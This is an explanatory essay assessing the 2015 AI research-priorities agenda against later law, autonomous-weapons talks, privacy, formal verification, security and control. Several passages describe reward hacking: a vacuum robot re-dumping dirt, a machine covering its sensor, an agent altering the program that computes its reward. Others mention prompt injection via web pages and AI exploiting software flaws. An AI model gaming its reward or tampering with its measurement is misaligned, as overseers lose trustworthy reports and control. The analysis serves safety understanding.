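
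Ryan Calo had argued that internet law would not fit robots well, because robots can injure people and can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. He proposed a Federal Robotics Commission, a small expert body that would mostly advise other agencies. One example he gave of the need for it was the investigation of Toyota cars that seemed to accelerate by themselves, for which the Department of Transportation had to borrow engineers from NASA. Congress never created the commission.

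Britain has come closest to Vladeck's idea. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for bad driving while the system is in charge. The government planned to have the whole scheme working in 2027.

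The European Union amended its ordinary law instead. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims still have to show a defect, but a court may presume one when the technology is too complex for them to prove it. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate directive on liability for AI. Relying on ordinary law is one answer, at least for injuries, to the document's question of whether AI needs its own body of law.

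### Small risks and large bills

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asks, as a question of machine ethics, how a self-driving car should weigh a slight risk of hurting someone against almost certain and expensive property damage.

Any workable standard has to let a car put people at some risk to protect property, but less than minimising expected cost would allow, and somebody has to choose the limit. Economists would put a price on the injury. For its own decisions, the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million and preventing a serious injury at about a tenth of that, say $1.4 million. Suppose a car can save a $140,000 cargo by swerving towards a cyclist. The expected cost of the injury equals the value of the cargo when the chance of seriously injuring the cyclist is 10 per cent (0.1 × $1.4 million = $140,000),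 so a car that minimised expected cost would swerve if the chance were 5 per cent. Few people would accept that. But a strict rule against risking people for the sake of property would rule out all deliveries, because every delivery van puts somebody at a tiny risk.

The drafters also asked how to involve the public. The largest attempt was the Moral Machine, a website on which Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues at MIT collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 scenes in which a driverless car's brakes had failed, and chose whether the car would stay on course or swerve, which determined who died. The scenes varied in nine ways, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. In the results, published in Nature in 2018, visitors most strongly preferred to save people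 over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and people in more unequal countries were more willing to spare the rich over the poor.

The visitors were self-selected, and most were young, educated men. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made a more damaging criticism in 2020. When they let people choose to treat both groups equally, most did so where the groups differed in traits such as sex or status. The website didn't offer that option, so it partly created the prejudices it measured. It also removed the hard part of the drafters' question by making every death certain. Real cars brake under uncertainty, and their designers have to decide how much uncertainty should make a car slow down.

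"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asks whether trade-offs like these should be "the subject of national standards". Germany set such a standard in its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which requires systems to give human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable and forbids them to weigh people by personal characteristics. This rules out much of what visitors to the Moral Machine said they wanted. The law does not specify how small a risk to a person must be before property damage can outweigh it.

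### Can an autonomous weapon obey the law of war?

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asks whether lethal autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The only source it cites on this point is a 2000 article about environmental treaties, probably because the article's title begins with "Autonomous".

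Better sources on autonomous weapons were available. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots announced that month that AAAI had scheduled a debate for 29 January 2015 between Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch. Arkin had argued for years that a robot might obey the law better than a soldier, because it feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. This is plausible for telling a tank from a bus, but much less so for judging whether harm is excessive, since the value of destroying a tank depends on the rest of the battle and there is no common unit for comparing it with lives.

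A commander can make that judgment in advance if the weapon has a narrow task. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles in open sea raises few legal problems, but the same software searching a town for six hours raises many, because the street may have changed by the time the weapon fires. So whether an autonomous weapon can be lawful depends mostly on where and for how long a person lets it search.

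### Can anyone define autonomy?

The drafters doubted that a ban could rest on a precise definition. In July 2026 Just Security, an online journal of law and security, described autonomy as a spectrum that different communities divide in different ways. The Pentagon has three categories, which roughly match the academic talk of a human "in" or "on" the loop:

| Pentagon category | Academic term | What the person does |
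|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Chooses the targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack |
| Autonomous | Out of the loop | Switches the weapon on, after which it finds its own targets |

A landmine fits the last row, since it attacks whoever steps on it. But the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), exempts mines, and governments tend to define autonomous weapons in ways that leave out those they already have.

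The line may also be in the wrong place. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the weapon to define is the software that links sensors, targeting and launchers, not the drone at the end of the chain. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive and ordered a review every year after that. If one government thinks its definition needs review every year, a treaty meant to last for decades will need a very loose one.

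### The July 2015 letter

FLI's second open letter, which some journalists confused with the first, did not settle the definition. When Russell and Toby Walsh presented it, over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). The signatories included 14 current or former presidents of AI and robotics societies.

The signatories counted armed quadcopters that hunt for people who match a description as autonomous weapons, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. They predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and argued that if one major power developed them, a global arms race would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive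 autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

Their forecast of the technology has held up. The arms race has begun too, although armed drones that pick their own targets have so far appeared only in "some select instances", according to activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The weaker part of the letter was enforcement, which the drafters had questioned in January. Chemical weapons need factories that inspectors can visit, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine with different software, which an army can change after the inspectors leave. A ban would therefore have to work mainly by making such weapons shameful to use. That approach has had some success with landmines, which many armies gave up without inspections.

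### What does "meaningful human control" mean?

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asks how to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 had popularised by 2013. Governments have not agreed on a definition. A person's presence is not enough. If one operator supervises 20 drones, and each proposes a target every two minutes, the operator has on average six seconds for each decision, which few people would call control.

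The US directive instead requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had never explained which level is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because what suits missile defence would not suit a raid on a village. Many people nevertheless think the directive requires a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the policy, calls this a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025). A commander may exercise judgment once, when launching the weapon, and never see the target.

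A careful decision made two hours before a drone attacks a radar can satisfy "appropriate judgment", but "meaningful control", as campaigners use it, requires somebody who can notice an ambulance stopping beside the radar and call off the attack.

The drafters' later version also asks how responsibility can stay with "specific human actors". According to a summary by the Department of Defense, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care. That covers everyone from the general to the operator, so it does not identify a specific person. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would go a little further. It would put the requirement for human judgment into law and require designs that leave commanders with "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves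 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but it does not spell out what human judgment involves, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. At the conference's mid-point, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed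 (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, traces how the text shrank:

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly restating existing law |
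| Friday night | Agree on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

In this convention a protocol is a treaty, but an "instrument" can be anything. Russia reportedly refused even the word "negotiate". Løvold is a partisan, but the agency reports describe the same outcome. States will work for two more years on a text that may bind nobody and that any one of them can still veto. Tegmark, who helped organise the 2015 letter, complained that states had agreed merely to talk "for the 14th year".

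The majority could leave and negotiate a separate treaty, as groups of willing states did when they gave up on this convention and banned landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Both treaties have changed what many armies do, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither and would probably stay out of a similar one on autonomous weapons.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

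On 20 November 2026, the day before the Geneva talks ended, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who had met in Shenzhen, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agreement more narrowly, as a promise that AI would not launch major strikes on its own, and adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

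Someone is "involved" if they switch the weapon on, so the agreement need not restrict either army. American plans continue to move the other way. On 2 October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a clearer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

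*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* also raises the risk of "accidental" battles, in which machines react to each other faster than people can intervene. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A hotline cannot stop the first exchange of fire, but it could keep a malfunction from becoming a war, and neither side has to define autonomy to use it.

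### Privacy

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asks how AI's ability to interpret data from cameras, phone lines and emails should interact with the right to privacy. Interpreting such data used to require people. A city with 1,000 cameras records 24,000 hours of footage a day, which would take 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts to watch. For most of history, the labor surveillance required protected people more than any law did, and AI has removed that protection.

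The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records, even though the phone company already holds them. The majority reasoned that such records let police reconstruct a person's whole life after the fact and at little expense. But Congress has passed no general privacy law, and American agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

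The European Union goes further. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. It also bans police from identifying people by their faces in public places in real time, except for purposes such as finding kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack. These exceptions weaken the ban because police can use them only if the cameras and software are already in place.

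The drafters also thought that the benefits of large data sets would depend on preserving privacy, and cited a method from 2000 that adds random noise to each person's data. The noise hides individuals but averages out over a large group. Differential privacy, a more rigorous method that grew out of this approach, protected the published results of the 2020 US census. It does little about surveillance, which aims to learn about particular people.

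### What should computer scientists do?

On professional ethics, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" mostly lists projects. One is a set of robotics principles from a British research council, which state that people, not robots, are the responsible agents and that someone should be legally responsible for each robot.

Since then, engineers have had the most influence when they refused to do something. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to drop its limits on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop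 using its products. Tegmark responded that lawmakers should write such limits into law and that basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy, a point that Google's reversal supports.

### How to judge an AI law

The research priorities document suggests six criteria for judging a policy. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a good test of them. It requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train the largest AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it.

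| Criterion | How SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Verifiable compliance | Mixed: anyone can see whether a framework exists, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether staff follow it |
| Enforceability | Weak: the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's revenue |
| Reducing risk | Modest: companies must report serious incidents and may not punish whistleblowers, but they choose their own safeguards |
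| Not stifling development | Good: nobody needs permission to train or release a model |
| Adoptability | Good: it passed a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill |
| Adapting over time | Fair: a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them |

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists criteria for judging policies but gives them no weights, and adoptability conflicts with risk reduction. SB 53 does best on these criteria where it requires least of companies. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the need for consensus made adoptability the only criterion that counted, and the talks settled on the verb "elaborate". The list also has no criterion for who bears a policy's costs, although the paper's puzzle about carmakers who halve traffic deaths and get 20,000 lawsuits raises that question.

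## What did it mean by making AI systems robust?

Russell and colleagues devote the rest of the near-term half to how engineers can prevent accidents, and they sort the ways an AI system can fail into four. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The braking software may have a bug, so that it doesn't do what its designers specified (verification). It may do what they specified, but they forgot that people sometimes cross the road away from a crossing (validity). Somebody may have tampered with the car (security). Or the car may have asked its driver to take over too late to avoid the crash (control).

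### Verification

A proof about a program covers every input that meets the proof's assumptions, whereas testing shows only that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried. For an AI agent, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives such a proof the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ".

A car travelling at 20 metres a second detects obstacles 50 metres ahead, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 43 metres to stop. Let φ be the claim that the sensor and the road are as good as described, and ψ the requirement that the car stop before it reaches the obstacle. Because 43 metres is less than 50, ψ follows from φ. On ice, the car brakes at only 2 metres per second squared and needs 110 metres to stop. The theorem is still true,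 but it no longer applies because φ is false.

The drafters' main example of success was seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may do. In 2009 its developers proved that the code matches a formal specification, which rules out crashes and unsafe operations. The proof covered 8,700 lines of C code and took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to write, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The drafters also cite HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA to build software this way. In 2015 DARPA gave professional hackers access to one part of the computer on an unmanned helicopter running seL4, and they could not break into the rest.

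AI systems are harder to verify than an operating system kernel. The kernel runs on a processor with a published specification, but no such specification exists for the streets a self-driving car drives on. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggests proving something weaker, that a system acts correctly given what it believes. This is useful but limited, since a car that wrongly believes the road is empty can accelerate towards a child and still meet the proven guarantee.

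Learning adds another difficulty, because the designers no longer write the rules the system follows. Statistical learning theory does offer guarantees. In the simplest case, a program chooses from *H* possible rules and finds one that fits all *m* of its training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new examples is below ε if

*m* ≥ (ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can be in 2^32,000,000 different states, so ln *H* is about 22 million. To guarantee an error rate below 1 per cent, its designers would need about 2.2 billion labelled examples. ImageNet, the standard image collection of the time, provided about 1.2 million for training classifiers. Real networks learn from far fewer examples, but without the guarantee. The formula also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, which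 is rarely true for a machine that moves around.

The drafters hoped that engineers could verify AI systems module by module. If one part of a car perceives, another predicts and a third plans, engineers can prove something about each part and combine the proofs. The requirement ψ proved for the camera module ("reports every obstacle within 50 metres") becomes one of the assumptions φ in the proof for the planner. The drafters admitted that researchers lacked a formal "algebra" for comparing such designs. Development has since mostly moved away from modularity. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are built around very large networks that companies train as a whole, with no separate part for goals or predictions that anyone could verify on its own.

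*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* already raised the possibility that good software-engineering standards might give more confidence than formal proof, or that proof might be too expensive for the teams closest to superintelligence when it mattered. It suggested studying the most hazardous kinds of bug instead, such as those that stay dormant in ordinary testing and "Heisenbugs", which disappear when a programmer runs the code in a debugger.

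### Proving things about a network

To prove something about a trained network, a tool has to account for every input in some range. Suppose one artificial neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool calculates such ranges layer by layer. If the lowest possible final score for "stop sign" is higher than the highest possible score for anything else, the network will answer "stop sign" for every input in the range.

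Ranges lose information about how neurons are related. If two neurons both copy the same *x*, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This imprecision usually grows with each layer until the tool can prove nothing. The best tools reduce it by splitting the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, but each extra neuron can double the number of cases. This exponential growth made Selman sceptical in 2015.

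Researchers have compared tools for verifying neural networks in a competition every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the field "an open problem". A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, since a false proof of safety is worse than none. The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but its inclusion doesn't mean the tools can prove much about a network that big.

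The contest's transformers, the type of network behind language models, had to be much smaller. The two have two and three layers, and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. For each image, a tool has 100 seconds to prove that the network's answer stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Some openly available language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the contest's largest network.

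More computing power would not solve the whole problem, because nobody can write a formal definition of "there is a pedestrian in this picture". Most of the contest's requirements are therefore substitutes, such as requiring that small changes to an image don't change its label, or that an output stays within a range. A network that mistakes a child for a shadow would meet the labeling requirement if it made the same mistake after every small change to the image.

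### Proving things about code

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported much faster progress on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a theorem that no input under 64 megabytes makes the program crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own checks. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test one by one.

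The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs along the way. Another account puts the length at a billion lines. Either length is too much for anyone to read, but no one has to. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

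| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem | Competition transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the proof | An operating-system kernel | Compiled code of 123 libraries | The trained network itself |
| Property | Code matches a full specification | No crash on any input under 64 MB | Same label after tiny changes to one image |
| Author of the proof | People, over 20 person-years | Claude, in a few weeks | A search program, in up to 100 seconds |

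The speed-up over seL4 is real but smaller than the table suggests, because not crashing is a much weaker property than meeting a specification. The φ of these proofs also includes a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor that runs one thread at a time. RISC-V is less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published the same month, presents a proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux.

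These proofs are about code that AI checks or writes, not about the AI itself. A deceptive model could have written the same 180 million lines, and they would be just as sound, provided that people had checked the statements of the theorems. The proofs give no information about what Claude will do when somebody asks it to book a flight. They support the drafters' hope of building AI systems "on top of verified substrates" much more than their hope of verifying the systems themselves.

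### Validity

A verified system can still do harm. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible repeatedly dumps out the same dirt and collects it again.

Suppose it earns 1 point per gram collected, the room holds 100 grams, collecting them takes 10 minutes and dumping them takes 1. The robot has a two-hour shift:

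| Plan | Time used | Points | Floor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stop | 10 minutes | 100 | Clean |
| Clean, then dump and re-clean ten times | 10 + 10 × 11 = 120 minutes | 1,100 | Clean |

A machine that maximises points will choose the second plan, and the room will be dirty or noisy all evening. If the shift lasted 121 minutes, the robot would lose nothing by dumping the dirt once more at the end. The software has no bug, and a proof that it collects the most dirt possible would be correct.

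"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" proposes rewarding a clean floor instead. Suppose the robot loses 1 point at the end of each minute for every gram still on the floor. If it cleans once, it loses 90 + 80 + … + 0 = 450 points and nothing after that. Each round of dumping and recleaning would lose it at least another 550, so it cleans once and stops. The new rule still doesn't account for the vase in the corner, and a more capable machine might find it easier to cover the dirt sensor than to clean.

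"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes two ways a system can behave badly even when the proof holds. The requirement ψ may be wrong, as it is for the vacuum cleaner, or the assumption φ may be false. For example, a robot with a good requirement to clean the floor will swallow an earring if it was built on the assumption that everything small on the floor is dirt. An engineer can tell the two apart by asking whether the harm would have happened if φ had been true. Without an earring on the floor, this robot would have done no harm, but the vacuum cleaner would still dump its dirt. The distinction matters because a false φ calls for better sensors or a system that notices when its assumptions fail, while a wrong ψ means people have to reconsider what they wanted.

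One of the competition's traffic-sign networks shows how quickly φ can fail for a learning system. Its designers trained it on German road signs, and it recognised 96 per cent of them. Among the sign types that the countries share, it recognised 88 per cent in Belgium and 82 per cent in China.

No proof can show that ψ is right, since nobody has formally defined "beneficial" or "desirable". The drafters add that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. This matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the main difficulty is now choosing specifications and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have little reason to exaggerate what a proof leaves out. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but gains little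 confidence in a system from hearing that it has been formally verified.

A side project by Anthropic illustrates this point. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, along with a proof that it follows Python's rules. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both it and the standard interpreter, and 99.95 per cent gave the same result, according to OpenNET. The other 0.05 per cent, about 850 programs, were known edge cases. The proof could not reveal them because it compared the code with a written version of the rules, not with the Python that people use.

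"Does not crash" is easy to write as ψ, but it misses many failures. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies programs that break unwritten rules about how they should work. For example, a banking program that lets one customer read another's statement doesn't crash, so automated detectors rarely catch the bug. The researchers tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. A model can guess what a program is for, much as a human reviewer would, but the guess may be wrong.

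### Security

The security section of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins with ordinary bugs, because a program without flaws gives an attacker nothing to exploit. It mentions two famous ones from 2014, Heartbleed and the Bash bug. Heartbleed let a visitor send a server a short message, claim that it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and get back that much of the server's memory, sometimes with passwords in it. DARPA's SAFE programme was designing hardware to block such errors. The Bash bug affected Bash, a program that runs typed commands, which also ran commands that an attacker had hidden after a definition it was reading. Protecting memory would have stopped Heartbleed but not the Bash bug, because Bash read no memory it shouldn't have.

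The drafters said little about a weakness specific to machine learning, in which an attacker fools a network without breaking into anything. In late 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, mostly at Google and including Ilya Sutskever, who later signed the letter, showed that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a picture of a panda, altered in a way people could not see, that a network classified as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

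Goodfellow's explanation starts with a network whose score is the sum of each input multiplied by a weight. An attacker who changes every input by ε, always in the harmful direction, moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. For a picture with 150,528 colour values, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5, easily enough to change the answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. Ordinary noise is therefore harmless, and testing with it doesn't show what an attacker could do.

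Researchers later fooled a road-sign classifier by putting a few stickers on a stop sign. Language models have a related weakness, because someone can hide instructions in a web page that a model reads. Proofs about the surrounding software don't prevent either attack, since the software is working as intended. The annual verification competition is partly an attempt to rule out such attacks, which is why so many of its tasks involve small changes to images.

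### Attackers and defenders

The near-term section of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* says AI will probably help both attackers and defenders in computer security. It suggests using AI to detect intrusions, analyse malware and find exploitable flaws. The long-term section says it is unclear whether AI will make security easier or harder, but adds that "from a cryptographic perspective" the conflict seems to favour defenders.

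In cryptography, defenders have a great advantage, because each extra bit in a secret key adds almost no work for them and doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Software is harder to defend. Suppose a program has 50 exploitable flaws, the defenders fix 45, and an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of finding each of the other five. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent. If the defenders fix all but one, it is still 30 per cent. They gain an advantage like the one in cryptography only by removing a whole class of flaws at once, which a proof can do.

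AI systems have become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic tested its models on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while its successor, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times. Fixed flaws still matter because many people are slow to update, and a published fix shows attackers where to look.

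Fixing flaws has not kept up with finding them. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how Anthropic's free scanner examined radare2, a tool for analysing programs that pancake maintains as a hobby. The resulting email contained 372 reports, and pancake tested them all and found no false alarms. The project's policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours, which would leave less than four minutes for each. Mozilla, by contrast, had over 100 developers, who took about two months to fix 271 flaws found by Mythos.

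Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws its models have found, but the totals are rough. According to its *About this dashboard*, the company lowered three totals in November 2026 because many reports were duplicates. *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes a flaw in the code that most servers use to start up. The company's researchers expected that even a finished fix could take months to reach those machines.

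The drafters' guess that defenders would have the advantage may still prove right for software that has a large staff or has been formally verified. So far, AI has probably helped attackers more than defenders when the target is a hobby project or a server that nobody updates.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes the hopeful case that security may come to depend on proving vulnerabilities absent instead of racing to patch them. Galois has a commercial interest in formal verification, but the 123 libraries show that the idea is practical for at least one large class of flaw. It would not stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password, since that requires no bug.

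### Control

The main near-term example of control in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is a car returning control to its driver, which the paper calls "a promising area for further research". It also proposes studying how people and computers should divide tasks, so that human judgement goes to the decisions where it is most valuable.

A handover from car to driver works only if the warning gives the driver enough time to take control. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. A warning timed for the average driver would come too late for slower ones, and no car sensor works reliably at 800 metres.

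Better automation can make the problem worse. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that an operator who rarely has to act gets out of practice and becomes less attentive, but still has to take over in the hardest cases. Google saw this in 2013, when it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways. Cameras recorded them putting on make-up and napping. Google gave up on handovers and set out to build cars that needed no driver, though its managers did not explain this publicly until later.

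On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. It identified the danger with 1.2 seconds left, then held off braking for another second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The alert to the driver, who had been looking at a phone, sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. In the terms of the research priorities document, the design's assumptions about its environment, φ, were false, and the handover to the driver came far too late to make up for it.

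Regulators and carmakers have since reduced their reliance on the driver. United Nations rules for cars that drive themselves in motorway traffic give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond, and the car must stop itself if the driver does not. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its remote staff advise the car but do not steer it.

A driverless car must be able to stop safely by itself, and designers can get that requirement wrong too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a knock on the side of the car, so the taxi pulled over to the kerb as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but the rule did not allow for someone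 being under the car.

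## How were powerful systems to be given the right goals?

Once engineers knew that a driverless taxi might drag someone, they could rewrite its rule about pulling over. The long-term half of the agenda concerns systems that might act on their own across many areas of life, where a badly chosen goal could do far more harm before anyone corrected it. Russell and colleagues asked how to give such systems goals that match people's goals, and how to be sure that a system would still behave well after rewriting itself.

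### Writing the goals down

The most direct way to give a machine a goal is to write a utility function that covers every outcome it might bring about. The drafters thought this impractical. They wrote, for example, that even a literal translation of a body of law into a utility function was "far beyond our current capabilities", and that the result would work badly because legislators expect people with ordinary human values to interpret what they write.

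Legal philosophers have argued since 1958 about an imaginary by-law that bans vehicles from a park. The by-law clearly covers cars, but almost nobody would apply it to an ambulance answering a call or to a child's toy lorry, though it mentions neither. A utility function must assign a number to each of these cases, and to all the cases its designers never imagined.

Designers cannot use legal penalties to set the cost a self-driving car assigns to breaking the law. If speeding saves a delivery car $5 of time per trip, the fine is $200, and the police catch 1 speeding car in 100, the expected fine is $2. A car that treats the fine as the cost of speeding will therefore speed on every trip. If its designers instead set the cost at a billion dollars, a one-in-a-million risk of drifting over the limit has an expected cost of $1,000, so the car will never make a trip.

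*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* considered letting a machine learn ethics from people's behaviour and writings. It suggested that written rules might be enough for a self-driving car but would be hard to pin down for a superintelligence. However, people might be unable to inspect the learned ethics, and the machine might misread the context of its examples. The survey also asked whose values should count and who should decide.

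### Rewards that a machine can game

In reinforcement learning, nobody has to list every outcome. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The drafters warned that very capable learners would run into something like Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt exploits a badly chosen reward. A more capable agent might take over the reward signal itself, for example by altering the program that calculates it.

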